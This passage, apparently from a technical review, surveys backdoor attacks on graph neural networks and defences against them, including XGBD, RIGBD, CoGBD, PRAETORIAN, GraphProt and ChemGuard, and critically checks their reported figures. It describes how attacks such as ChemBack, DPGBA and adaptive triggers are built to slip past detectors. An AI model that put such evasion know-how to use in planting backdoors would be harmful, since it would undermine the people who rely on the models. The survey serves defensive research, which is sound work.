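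The method then deletes the important edges from any graph it flags and classifies what remains of the graph. It has to choose how many edges to delete without knowing the trigger's size. Jiang and Li reason that a small trigger concentrates the importance on a few edges, so they keep a share of the edges equal to the scores' standard deviation divided by their mean. Suppose a graph has ten edges, of which the trigger's two score 0.9 and the other eight score 0.3. The mean is 0.42, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the ratio is 0.57, so the method deletes four edges, two more than it needs to. If the trigger instead has eight edges that score 0.9 and the other two score 0.3, the ratio is 0.31, so the method deletes seven edges and leaves one of the trigger's edges in place.

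The method reduced the attack success rate on MUTAG from 77% to 5% for triggers about a fifth the size of an average graph. On the AIDS compounds, clean accuracy fell by 4 percentage points. Most of the triggers the method missed were in sparse graphs, where every edge matters to the prediction. This is a drawback for molecules, which are sparse graphs with about as many bonds as atoms.

Someone who receives a pre-trained model can use this method unchanged after adding a classifier. The method needs only the finished model, some clean graphs and the incoming graph.

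The score did less well in later tests. Guan, Du and Liu (2023), in *XGBD*, ran it on three datasets against three attacks and found AUCs of 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. They used GNNExplainer, while Jiang and Li used integrated gradients, an explainer that adds up the model's gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two sets of results.

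### Poisoned graphs and learning speed

Guan and colleagues began with the idea behind ABL, the image defence mentioned earlier, which picks out the examples that a model learns fastest. They poisoned 10% of the training graphs, trained for one round, and selected the 10% of graphs with the lowest loss. Only 28.6% of the selected graphs were poisoned on AIDS and 38.2% on ENZYMES, a set of protein structures. Random selection would have given 10%, so the signal exists but is weak, and a defender relying on it would lose many clean graphs. Like the GCleaner paper, Guan and colleagues suggest that graph triggers are harder to learn than image triggers.

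Their method, XGBD, uses an explainer to widen the gap:

1. It trains a helper model on the suspect data with the loss (ℓ − 0.5)², where ℓ is the ordinary loss for one graph.
2. An explainer extracts a small subgraph from each training graph, and the method adds that subgraph's immediate neighbours.
3. The helper model classifies the subgraph alone, and the method flags the graph if ℓ is at most 0.00001.

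The last step requires the helper model to give the recorded label a probability of at least 99.999%. A trigger alone may be enough to reach that probability, but a fragment of a clean graph usually lacks some of the evidence for the label. The step measures nearly the same thing as Jiang and Li's infidelity.

The first step uses an unusual loss function that should keep clean graphs at a loss of about 0.5, or a probability of 61% for the recorded label. Guan and colleagues say poisoned graphs are not held there because they are easy to learn. But the formula does not favour poisoned graphs, since losses of 0.1 and 0.9 both give 0.16 and training pushes both back towards 0.5. In their ablation test, the first step raised accuracy from 95% to 98% and AUC from 0.93 to 0.94, which is within the spread between runs.

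XGBD classified 92% to 98% of the graphs correctly, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 90% when a tenth of the graphs are poisoned. Against GTA on AIDS, XGBD's accuracy was 96%. If all the errors were missed triggers, it missed 40% of the poisoned graphs, and if all were false alarms, it flagged 4.4% of the clean ones. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of poisoned graphs, ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. On AIDS, ABL had a higher AUC than XGBD against two of the three attacks.

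The explainer's size limit also helped because it was close to the true trigger size. Guan and colleagues allowed subgraphs of size 4 for MUTAG and AIDS, where triggers had about 3 to 4 nodes, and size 6 for ENZYMES, where they had about 6 to 7. A defender would not know the trigger sizes. On MUTAG, however, the method worked as well or better when the triggers were larger.

XGBD's default explainer, SubgraphX, took 23 seconds per compound in the AIDS dataset, or about 13 hours for all 2,000. A faster explainer would finish in 21 minutes with similar accuracy.

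XGBD is for someone who has the training data and can discard the poisoned part. Someone who receives a finished encoder could apply only the last two steps to incoming graphs, using their own copy of the model in place of the helper. The ablation test suggests that the special loss is not essential, but Guan and colleagues tested only graphs the model had trained on.

### Seven signals instead of one

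Downer and colleagues found that explainers often return only part of a trigger, mixed with clean nodes. They therefore also use other information that GNNExplainer produces while it searches. For each training graph, they compute seven numbers:

| Metric | Definition | Expected with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | Highest class probability for the explained subgraph alone | Higher |
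| ES | Jiang and Li's score, computed from all class probabilities | Higher |
| Connectivity | Edges of the original graph that join nodes of the explained subgraph, divided by the number of those nodes | Higher |
| Node degree variance | Variance of the number of edges per node in the whole graph | Higher |
| Subgraph degree variance | The same variance within the explained subgraph | Higher |
| Elbow | Training step at which the explainer's loss falls most | Earlier |
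| Curvature | 1 − the loss at the elbow, rescaled so that the highest loss is 1 and the lowest is 0 | Higher |

The last two measures are based on the assumption that an explainer finds a strong trigger quickly. The expectation reverses for small triggers, so Downer and colleagues calculate how many standard deviations each measure is from the clean average.

The detector flags a graph if at least k of its metrics fall in the suspicious outer quarter of the values for known clean graphs. Downer and colleagues recommend k = 2 as a default.

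This rule inevitably flags many clean graphs. If each metric counts against a quarter of them, the average clean graph has 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 metrics against it. At least one clean graph in eight must then have two or more metrics against it, and more than half would if the metrics were independent.

Downer and colleagues measure success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged graphs that are backdoored) and recall (the share of backdoored graphs that the detector flags). F1 depends heavily on how many of the test graphs are backdoored. The team poisoned 20% of the training data, but their accuracy figures imply a much higher share in the tests. When k is 7, the detector flags almost nothing, so its accuracy should roughly equal the share of clean graphs. That accuracy was 53% for random triggers and 13% for clean-label triggers, which the attacker adds to graphs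 that already belong to the target class.

The table uses this to estimate the share of backdoored graphs and the F1 of a detector that flags every graph. The estimates are rough because they come from averages over many datasets and settings. The other attacks use a small recurring motif (Motif), changes fitted to each graph (TRAP), random patterns on nodes that matter little (LIN), or triggers made to evade this detector (Adaptive).

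| Attack | Estimated share backdoored | F1 if every graph is flagged | Downer and colleagues, k = 2 | Jiang and Li | XGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47% | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Clean-label | 87% | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Motif | 58% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| TRAP | 56% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| LIN | 48% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive | 45% | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

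The seven metrics together do better than either earlier method against every attack. In four of the six cases, they also beat the detector that flags everything. Jiang and Li's score never beats that detector, and XGBD beats it only against LIN.

Downer and colleagues report that their method beat the earlier ones in 34 of 36 comparisons. The count should be 32 of 34, because two comparisons were never run, as the motif attack did not work on those datasets, and Jiang and Li's score did better in two others. Downer and colleagues also used the best k for each dataset in these comparisons, which a defender could not have known in advance.

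By the same rough arithmetic, the default rule caught about 78% of the random triggers and flagged about 18% of the clean graphs. If 20% of a training set were poisoned, the rule's F1 would be about 0.62 instead of 0.79. If 1% were poisoned, only about one flagged graph in 24 would contain a trigger.

In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows the detector and generates triggers whose edges GNNExplainer rates as unimportant. The detector's F1 score was 0.72 on these triggers, slightly below the 0.79 for random triggers, and the attack's success rate stayed about the same. The elbow and curvature metrics detected these triggers most often. The attack was not designed to evade those two metrics, so one that was might be harder to detect. Downer and colleagues could not test GTA because of problems with its source code.

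In principle, a recipient of a model could compute these metrics for incoming graphs, since the metrics require only the model and some clean graphs. ES uses the graph's label, so the recipient would have to substitute the model's prediction. The bigger obstacle is that the default rule would block roughly one in five or six legitimate graphs, which few operators could accept when attacks are rare.

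### Counterfactual explanations

*DMGNN* looks for a part of the graph whose removal restores the original label. This is a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. This approach can reveal triggers that tests for unusual features miss because the triggers resemble normal data.

The method adds random noise to a graph's edges and trains a second network to turn the noisy graph back into a plausible one. The training objective is

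loss = λ × counterfactual loss + distribution loss

counterfactual loss = −log(1 − probability of the original prediction)

The counterfactual loss is 3.0 if the rebuilt graph still gets its original label with a probability of 0.95, and 0.1 if that probability drops to 0.10. The distribution loss keeps the rebuilt graph close to the original, so the network can't change the label by making large changes to the graph. *DMGNN* sets λ to 0.1.

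To identify the target class, the method checks whether the subgraph it found for a class also moves nodes of other classes into that class. A trigger should do this consistently, unlike ordinary features. The method then selects the subgraphs that best explain the target class and deletes them from the training data.

The DMGNN paper tests its defence only on node classification and leaves whole graphs for future work, although DMGNN is often listed with detectors for graph classification. Across four networks and three attacks, DMGNN reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 86–96% to 0.5–2.5%, while accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points. RIGBD, an earlier defence for node classifiers, left an ASR of 6–13%. Without DMGNN's counterfactual loss, the ASR on the largest network was 72%.

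These results measure how well the cleaned data works for training, but not how many of the deleted subgraphs were triggers. The method also needs the poisoned data. A recipient could run the same search on a single incoming graph, but clean graphs have counterfactuals too. With only one graph, the recipient can't check whether the same pattern moves other graphs into the class.

### Can the molecule exist?

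When the graphs are molecules, a defender can start with a check that doesn't use a model. Nguyen and colleagues' check, ChemGuard, rejected most of the molecules from four graph attacks because they were chemically invalid or did not match their written formulas.

They applied the check to both the training data and the test molecules, and counted a rejected test molecule as a failed attack. The attackers tried to poison 10% of the training data. The table shows attack success rates for GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and a motif attack, and for ChemBack, which Nguyen and colleagues built to pass the check.

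| Dataset | Four graph attacks, no check | Four graph attacks, with check | ChemBack, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 61–73% | 46–54% | 69% |
| BACE | 48–83% | 13–27% | 99% |
| SIDER | 50–86% | 45–53% | 99% |
| Tox21 | 43–97% | 17–25% | 82% |

The check removed much of the graph attacks' success on BACE and Tox21 and less on the other two datasets. The remaining success on SIDER may not come from backdoors. A clean model is right only 63% of the time on that dataset, so it probably assigns many ordinary molecules to the target class by mistake.

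Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. On BBBP, only 8% of GTA's poisoned training molecules passed the check, but its ASR with the check was 54%. Since every rejected test molecule counts as a failure, at least 54% of the test molecules with triggers must have passed. The main results don't include a pass rate for test molecules, which would show whether molecules with triggers pass so much more often in testing than in training.

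ChemBack's ASR was the same with and without the check, because all of its molecules passed. Its triggers are chemically possible fragments that also make a molecule resemble genuine members of the target class. This resemblance protects it from later defences. Spectral Signatures, which removes training examples with unusual embeddings, cut the ASR to between 29% and 42% when Nguyen and colleagues left out the resemblance, but the ASR stayed between 69% and 99% when they kept it. None of the five defences they tried on BBBP and SIDER brought the full attack's ASR below 61%. They did not test any of the explanation-based detectors, so it is unknown how well these would work against ChemBack.

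A recipient can run such a check on every incoming molecule, and it takes almost no compute. But half of its benefit comes from keeping poisoned molecules out of training, and a downloaded encoder has already been trained. The attacker may also be able to choose which molecule to submit. Even if only a quarter of the molecules with triggers pass the check, the attacker can test them with the same public software and submit one that passes.

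### Why blending works for images only

STRIP, the image check introduced in the first section, blends the incoming picture with others and flags it as suspicious if the prediction does not change. Downer and colleagues point out that "mixing" two samples has no clear equivalent for graphs.

Blending relies on fixed positions, which pixels have and atoms lack. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to pair each atom of a 14-atom molecule with a different atom of a 19-atom one, and each pairing gives a different blend. Averaging also creates half-bonds, which don't occur in the classifier's training data.

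A defender could instead combine the two molecules into one graph without connecting them. If the readout adds up node embeddings, the combined graph's embedding is the sum of the two molecules' embeddings. In the earlier example, a simple classifier chooses the target class if the first number of the embedding exceeds the second. A molecule with the trigger has the embedding (3.8, 1.3), and adding an ordinary molecule at (1, 3) gives (4.8, 4.3), so the classifier still predicts the target class. It does the same for a genuine member of the target class at (4, 1), where the sum is (5, 4). The defender cannot tell the two cases apart this way because the backdoored encoder gives the triggered molecule an embedding close to that of the genuine member.

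### Voting over random subgraphs

Deleting parts of a graph is easier to define than blending. Zhang, Jia and colleagues proposed classifying many random subgraphs of the input and taking the most common label. If most subgraphs lack the complete trigger, the backdoor should not determine the result.

The size of the subgraphs is a compromise. For a molecule with 19 atoms and 19 bonds, three of whose atoms form the trigger, the numbers are:

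| Atoms kept | Average number of bonds left | Subgraphs with the whole trigger | Subgraphs with none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 1% | 38% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 12% | 9% |
| 15 | 11.7 | 47% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 15.1 | 70% | 0% |

If each subgraph has 17 atoms, the backdoor wins the vote. With 15, it narrowly loses, provided that it needs all three trigger atoms and the model classifies the other subgraphs correctly. Subgraphs of five atoms almost always break up the trigger, but they keep only about one of the molecule's bonds.

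Experiments show the same conflict. Downer and colleagues report that Xi and colleagues tried this kind of defence against GTA and found that it lowered clean accuracy, which limits the defence's practical use. In tests against TRAP, a version of the defence that samples 10% of the graph's structure during training significantly lowered clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded on most datasets.

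*GraphProt* (2025) tries to get a better result by choosing the subgraphs more carefully. It treats the model as a black box and requires only the incoming graph and a limited number of queries. It works in three steps:

1. It divides the nodes into two clusters by their connections, and separately into two clusters by their features. It removes the nodes that are in the smaller cluster both times, on the assumption that a trigger is a small and unusual part of the graph.
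2. It draws K subgraphs from the rest. One version chooses nodes at random, another takes one node from each of several connected regions, and a third also blanks out some of the features.
3. The model classifies every subgraph, and the class with the most votes wins.

In the version that uses regions, the number of regions is the number of nodes divided by K, rounded down. A molecule with 19 atoms and K = 5 therefore gives subgraphs of only three atoms. GraphProt reports that its method reduces the ASR about as well as defences with full access to the model and causes only a marginal loss of accuracy.

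They also prove a guarantee for the version with random nodes. If the vote is sufficiently one-sided, no trigger below a certain size can change the result, whatever it looks like and whichever class it targets. Suppose a trigger alters r of a graph's n nodes and each subgraph consists of s random draws, in which the same node can come up more than once. A subgraph that contains none of the altered nodes is identical with and without the trigger, so its vote stays the same. The share of votes that can change is therefore at most

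c = 1 − (1 − r/n)ˢ

In the worst case, all of these votes move from the leading class to the runner-up, so the result is safe if the leader is ahead by more than 2c votes. The published theorems add small corrections for rounding, and one theorem covers triggers that add new nodes.

For a 19-atom molecule and five draws, a one-atom trigger gives c = 0.24, so with two classes the leading class needs at least 74% of the votes. A two-atom trigger raises this to 93%. A three-atom trigger gives c = 0.58, and even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. Using three draws instead of five lowers the three-atom requirement to just over 90%, but the model would then have to classify molecules from three atoms at a time. The vote shares are also estimated from a sample, so an operator would need about 30 votes, all in agreement, to be 95% confident that the true share exceeds this 90% threshold.

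The argument for the guarantee assumes that the trigger does not affect which other nodes can be sampled. This may not hold with the filter, because the clusters depend on the whole graph and a trigger could change what the filter removes. The theorems describe sampling from the unfiltered graph.

GraphProt suits a recipient well because it works even if the supplier offers the model only as an online service. However, it doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor, and every prediction takes K queries instead of one. The guarantee is much stronger for large graphs. In an average Android call graph, with 5,736 functions, a three-node trigger and 100 draws give c = 0.05, so a lead of just over 10 percentage points is enough. But the model may not be able to recognise malware from 100 randomly chosen functions, few of which call each other.

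## Detectors for a single large graph

Most recent work on graph backdoors concerns node classification, where an attacker attaches triggers to a few nodes, called victims, in one large graph. In a typical experiment, the attacker gives each victim a trigger of three new nodes and changes the victim's label to the target class. The defender must train a classifier on this poisoned graph without the classifier learning the backdoor. One of the usual test graphs, OGB-arxiv, is a network of 169,343 research papers in 40 subject classes. Attackers typically use 565 victims there, so the trigger nodes make up about 1% of the graph.

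According to *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, image defences do badly in this setting partly because graph triggers vary widely and can blend into the data around them. The paper adds that people can often see that a picture is mislabelled, but can't see this for a node. The point about labels matters only for inspection by eye, which Neural Cleanse doesn't rely on, and the paper has no experiment that measures how much each factor contributes. Tests of ABL, the image defence that looks for quickly learned examples, do support the conclusion that image defences do badly here. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, ABL left DPGBA with an ASR of 97% on the citation network Cora and almost 100% on PubMed.

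### Dissimilar neighbours and unusual nodes

Connected nodes tend to have similar features, a property called homophily. Prune, one of the baselines in the GNNInfer experiments, uses this property by removing edges between nodes whose features have a low cosine similarity. It works well against GTA, whose triggers aren't designed to resemble the nodes they attach to. In tests on six datasets in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Prune reduced GTA's ASR from 75–100% to 0–28%.

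UGBA makes trigger nodes similar to the victims they are attached to, and Prune left its ASR at 91% to 99%. These triggers still look unusual compared with the graph as a whole, so outlier detection (OD) can find them. OD trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's data and then reconstructs it, and removes the nodes with the largest reconstruction errors. This reduced UGBA's ASR to below 2%. DPGBA trains its triggers to follow the distribution of clean nodes, and OD left its ASR at 90% to 99%.

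The paper that proposed Prune also introduced UGBA, and the paper that proposed OD also introduced DPGBA. Each attack evades the defence from the same paper by adding just one training objective. A defence that depends on what triggers look like is therefore unlikely to stay effective.

### Dropping edges at random

Zhang and colleagues' method, RIGBD, detects triggers by their effect on predictions. A trigger affects its victim only through the edge that joins them, so removing that edge should sharply change the victim's prediction. Most clean nodes don't depend this much on a single neighbour.

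RIGBD trains a model on the poisoned graph, then removes each edge with a probability of one half and classifies the nodes again. It repeats this K times, usually 20. If p is a node's original prediction and p₁ to p_K are the later ones, the node's score is

s = KL(p, p₁) + KL(p, p₂) + … + KL(p, p_K)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. Suppose there are two classes and a victim's probability for the target class is 0.95 with the trigger and 0.10 without it. Each round that removes the trigger's edge adds 1.99 to the score. This happens in about 10 of 20 rounds, for a total of about 20. A clean node whose probability drops from 0.80 to 0.75 in every round gets a score of only 0.14.

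Removing one edge at a time would be simpler, but it misses triggers attached by two edges, because either edge alone keeps the trigger working. Random dropping removes both edges in a quarter of the rounds. It is also faster, taking 0.09 seconds for ten rounds on OGB-arxiv, compared with 42.56 seconds for testing edges individually.

When computing these scores, RIGBD uses only the features of each node's neighbours, not the node's own. Suppose a node has the feature 1 and its four neighbours have 2, 4, 6 and 8. The neighbours' average is 5, and if two of them are removed at random, the expected average is still 5. If the average included the node itself, it would be 4.2 with all four neighbours and about 3.7 in expectation with two, so a clean node's embedding would shift just because it had lost edges.

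Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected embedding stays the same for any drop rate. The proof replaces the random number of surviving edges with its average. The result is exact for a plain average, as in the example, but only approximate for the weighted sums that RIGBD's network computes.

A second theorem bounds how far the embedding can deviate from its expected value in one round. The bound tightens as more neighbours survive, but it is too loose to be useful for ordinary nodes, so the case for RIGBD rests on its experiments. If OGB-arxiv's 128 features lie between −1 and 1 and the neural network's weights don't lengthen any vector, at least 1,420 neighbours must survive before the bound on the probability of deviating by 1 or more falls below 100%. The average paper in the dataset has about 14 neighbours.

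To choose which nodes to flag, RIGBD ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the first one as the target class. It then goes down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels. This rule always flags at least one node, so RIGBD cannot report that a graph is clean.

On OGB-arxiv, RIGBD found 85% to 96% of the victims, and 90% to 96% of the nodes it flagged were victims. In the final step, it trains a new classifier that learns the other labels as usual but lowers its confidence in the target class for the flagged nodes. Across six datasets and three attacks, this reduced the ASR to 0.34% or less, with clean accuracy about the same as an ordinary network's.

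The last step is necessary because deleting the triggers does not fully stop the attack. Zhang and colleagues removed every DPGBA trigger from Cora's training graph and trained a model on the clean remainder. The model still assigned 35% of nodes with new triggers to the target class, compared with 14% for random guessing. DPGBA's triggers resemble the usual neighbours of nodes in the target class, so they make even a clean model more likely to predict that class.

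Unlearning can also make up for poor detection. With only two rounds and a drop rate of 10%, RIGBD found 17% of the poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, but unlearning them cut the ASR to 1.9%. Deleting the same nodes left it at about 80%. A low ASR after the defence therefore doesn't show that the detector found most of the poisoned nodes.

### Triggers that use only features

SPEAR puts its trigger into the victim node's own features and leaves the topology unchanged. Because it adds no trigger edge, removing edges changes a victim's prediction no more than a clean node's. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports that RIGBD kept the attack success rates of three subgraph attacks below 15% on four datasets, while SPEAR's rate was still 62% on Cora and 90% to 100% on the others.

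The same difference appears with randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over copies of the graph with half of their edges removed. On Cora, the subgraph attacks had an ASR of 49% to 53% after smoothing, about the share of trigger edges that survive each round, while SPEAR had an ASR of 86%.

CoGBD, the method proposed in that paper, looks for both kinds of attack using one score, feature-based homophily, which is the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. If a node has the features (1, 0) and its neighbours average (0.8, 0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.8. An attack that changes the node's features to (0.6, −0.8) reduces it to 0. Attaching trigger nodes can also reduce the similarity by changing the neighbours' average.

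The table gives the average similarity for each kind of node.

| Nodes | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.320 | 0.835 |
| GTA victims | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.227 | 0.585 |
| GTA triggers | −0.117 | −0.046 | −0.106 | −0.101 |
| UGBA victims | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.265 | 0.710 |
| UGBA triggers | 0.158 | 0.202 | 0.277 | 0.800 |
| DPGBA victims | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.272 | 0.525 |
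| DPGBA triggers | 0.069 | 0.004 | −0.103 | 0.091 |
| SPEAR victims | 0.121 | 0.089 | 0.310 | 0.085 |

The clean figures come from graphs with subgraph attacks. The clean figures for SPEAR are nearly the same, except on OGB-arxiv, where the average is 0.814.

Every poisoned group has a lower average than the clean nodes. DPGBA's triggers stand out clearly, although the attack trains them to resemble normal data. The triggers look like ordinary nodes of the graph but not like the nodes around them.

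Some of the gaps are small, however. UGBA's triggers on OGB-arxiv average 0.800, compared with 0.835 for clean nodes, and SPEAR's victims on Flickr are only 0.010 below the clean average. The table doesn't show how much individual nodes vary. If the clean scores on OGB-arxiv were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than a third of the clean nodes would score below the average UGBA trigger, which is tens of thousands of nodes compared with 1,695 triggers.

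CoGBD nevertheless found all of UGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv, so it must use more than this similarity. It trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph and computes an error for each node:

error = |x − x̂|² + α|m − m̂|² + β|x − m̂|²

x is the node's features, m is the combined features of its neighbours, and x̂ and m̂ are the reconstructions. Only the third term compares the node with its neighbourhood, as the similarity score does. In an ablation test on OGB-arxiv, CoGBD reduced UGBA's ASR to 2.9% with all three terms. Leaving out any one term raised the ASR to between 43% and 56%.

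By default, CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It removes the edges of flagged nodes that have no label, which it takes to be triggers, and applies unlearning to those that do. On OGB-arxiv, 3% is about 5,000 nodes. SPEAR poisons only 565, so almost nine in ten of the flagged nodes are clean even if CoGBD finds every victim. To limit the damage, it weights each node by a suspicion score:

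suspicion = sigmoid( −(error − average error) / (τ × standard deviation of the errors) )

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. According to the method's description, a higher score means a more unusual node, but the minus sign gives more unusual nodes lower scores. With τ = 0.5, a node whose error is two standard deviations above average gets a suspicion score of 0.02, instead of the 0.98 it would get without the minus sign. The paper's introduction also describes the weights as inversely related to the errors, so it is unclear which version the experiments used.

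CoGBD reduced the attack success rate to at most 7.3% in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and it lowered clean accuracy by at most one percentage point compared with an undefended network. It flags 3% of the nodes even in a clean graph, but this lowered accuracy by less than one point.

### What the homophily theorem assumes

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* also offers a proof that any effective backdoor attack gives poisoned nodes a lower average similarity than clean ones, but the proof assumes much of its conclusion. It therefore does not rule out attacks that avoid this signal.

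Its first assumption is that the clean nodes' average is at least as high as the whole graph's average. Suppose 99% of the nodes are clean with an average of 0.80, and the other 1% are poisoned with an average of 0.90. The overall average is 0.801, above the clean average, so the assumption excludes this case. If every node is either clean or poisoned, the assumption holds exactly when the poisoned nodes' average is no higher than the clean nodes' average, which is nearly the conclusion.

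For subgraph attacks, the proof simply assumes that attaching a trigger lowers the victims' average similarity. For feature attacks, it assumes that moving a node towards the target class moves it away from its neighbours. That assumption may fail if the neighbours already resemble the target class. The proof also assumes that attackers have no reason to choose changes that increase similarity, but an attacker trying to evade CoGBD would. UGBA already does something similar with its trigger nodes.

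Even a drop in every victim's similarity would not be enough, because an attacker could choose victims that start at 0.95 and fall to 0.87, which is still above the clean average on OGB-arxiv. The measurements in the table are therefore better evidence than the theorem, but the paper tests only attacks that were not designed to evade CoGBD.

### Two ways to influence a node

PRAETORIAN, the method in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, is based on the fact that a trigger must influence its victim strongly enough to change the prediction. The trigger can do this through a few highly influential nodes or through the combined influence of many nodes.

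Suppose a trigger has two nodes. Adding either node alone raises the victim's score for the target class by 1, and adding both raises it by 5. The individual effects add up to 2, and the remaining 3 is a joint effect. The paper proves that if the total influence is at least Θ, the individual part or the joint part must be at least Θ/2, because two amounts below Θ/2 can't add up to Θ.

The theorem assumes that the total is large enough to detect, but it doesn't show that half of it would be. Ordinary neighbours can also have a decisive influence, so strong influence alone doesn't identify a trigger. The paper acknowledges that PRAETORIAN could wrongly flag heavily connected nodes and members of small minorities.

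Calculating the joint part exactly would mean testing every subset of the trigger's nodes, so PRAETORIAN estimates the two kinds of influence with simpler scores. For the external-influence score, it trains a classifier on the poisoned graph, hides one node's features and measures how much its neighbours' predictions change:

external score = average over the neighbours of ( KL + JS )

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed a fixed limit.

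The internal-correlation score comes from an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct a hidden node's features from the rest of the graph:

internal score = 1 / (1 − cos(x, x̂))³

The score is 8 if the reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the real features, and 1,000 if the similarity is 0.9. A high score means that the surrounding nodes predict the hidden node's features unusually well, which is expected if the same kind of trigger occurs hundreds of times in the graph.

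OD and CoGBD do the reverse and flag nodes that are hard to reconstruct. Both approaches can work because their autoencoders do different tasks. OD and CoGBD show the network every node and look for those that don't fit the usual patterns. PRAETORIAN hides a node and has the network predict it from its neighbours. The network can learn what normally accompanies the other parts of a trigger, so a trigger node can be easy to predict even when it is very unlike its neighbours.

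PRAETORIAN combines the two scores and spreads them along edges, so that triggers also raise the scores of their victims. It then checks whether the scores form two clearly separate groups. If they do, it puts the cut-off at the largest gap near the top of the ranking. If they don't, it flags nothing, but the paper doesn't report how often this prevents false alarms on clean graphs. If it flags nodes, the last step is again unlearning.

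The next table shows the ASR on OGB-arxiv with one score and with both. SBA is an early attack that attaches random subgraphs.

| Attack | Internal score only | External score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 0.03% | 48.6% | 0.03% |
| GTA | 96.0% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| UGBA | 0.16% | 99.1% | 0.05% |
| DPGBA | 0.02% | 92.7% | 0.00% |

Each score misses at least one attack almost completely when used alone. Which score works can also depend on the dataset. With only the internal score, UGBA's attack success rate was 0.16% on OGB-arxiv but 54% on PubMed. The external score alone reduced the PubMed rate to 4%.

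On average across four datasets and these four attacks, PRAETORIAN reduced the ASR from 85% to 0.55%. Clean accuracy was 0.62 percentage points lower than for a network trained on a clean graph. It found 95% of the victims and 91% of the trigger nodes, and more than 98% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned.

According to the abstract, earlier defences leave an average ASR above 20%, but the introduction gives a figure of at least 35%. The main results support the introduction. The best baseline, GNNGuard, is a general method that gives less weight to dissimilar neighbours. It left an average ASR of 35.05% and lost 3.1 points of accuracy. The abstract's figure is also true but understates the difference.

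Computing the scores took 43 seconds on Cora, 12 minutes on PubMed and 26 minutes on OGB-arxiv. The remaining steps added less than a minute. A faster version recalculates only the hidden node's surroundings and cuts detection time on OGB-arxiv to 5% of the original, though it is unclear which version took 26 minutes. Memory use on OGB-arxiv peaked at 10.7 GB, which fits on a single graphics card.

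PRAETORIAN's tests don't include SPEAR. The external score would probably be poorly suited to detecting it, because hiding a SPEAR victim's features shows how the victim affects its neighbours, while the trigger mainly affects the victim itself.

### Attackers who know the defence

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* tests PRAETORIAN against several attackers who try to evade it.

| Attacker's approach | ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence |
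|---|---|---|
| One-node triggers on 10 correctly labelled victims, based on DPGBA | 53.7% | 18.1% |
| The same, based on UGBA | 92.2% | 6.8% |
| Knows the detector's architecture | 72.3% | 3.0% |
| Trains against a full copy of the detector | 98.1% | 0.0% |
| Uses weaker triggers in training than in the attack | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| Several target classes, based on DPGBA | 90.4% | 0.0% |

The first approach is the most successful. A single node has no other trigger nodes to correlate with, and a victim that already belongs to the target class doesn't need much influence from the trigger to be classified that way. PRAETORIAN found only 26% of these trigger nodes when the attacker used 10 victims, but with 40 victims it found 60% and the attack success rate fell to 0.4%.

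Weaker triggers in training challenge the influence argument more directly, because a trigger needs its full influence only during the attack, while PRAETORIAN examines the training graph. In the settings tested, even the weakened triggers were strong enough for PRAETORIAN to detect. An attacker can't weaken them indefinitely, because the network has to learn the connection with the target class from them.

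The attacker with a full copy of the detector gained nothing. The attack also lowered clean accuracy to 72% even before any defence, about 12 points below that of a clean network.

An attacker can also add noise to the triggers to break up their internal correlation, and compensate with more victims or larger triggers. On Cora, reaching an ASR of 80% this way lowered clean accuracy by at least 10 points, which is the trade-off emphasised in the abstract. On PubMed, it lowered clean accuracy by only about 2 points, which a user might not notice. The attacker needed about 640 victims or triggers of about 50 nodes, and the paper argues that a simple check of how many edges each node has would reveal changes on this scale, but it doesn't report testing one.

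### Conflicting results for RIGBD

The baselines in these papers are hard to compare. All three papers tested RIGBD against DPGBA on the same four datasets and reported very different attack success rates:

| Source | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* | 12.4% | 1.6% | 9.8% | 0.02% |
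| *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* | 75.5% | 95.9% | 85.7% | 61.5% |

The number of victims may explain part of the difference. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* used 10 on Cora and 40 on PubMed, a quarter as many as in the other two papers. It reports that UGBA's ASR under RIGBD rose from 0.4% to 92% with 10 victims instead of 40 and a lower pruning threshold. Since both settings changed at once, it isn't clear which one mattered.

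The explanation doesn't work for Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where all three papers used the same number of victims. The way the triggers are attached may play a role there. On OGB-arxiv, the version of DPGBA in the PRAETORIAN experiments joins each trigger to its victim by three edges. Random dropping removes all three in only one round in eight, so the victim's score would be about a quarter of its value with a single edge. But over 20 rounds, 93% of victims would still lose all three edges at least once, so this is unlikely to explain an ASR of 61% by itself.

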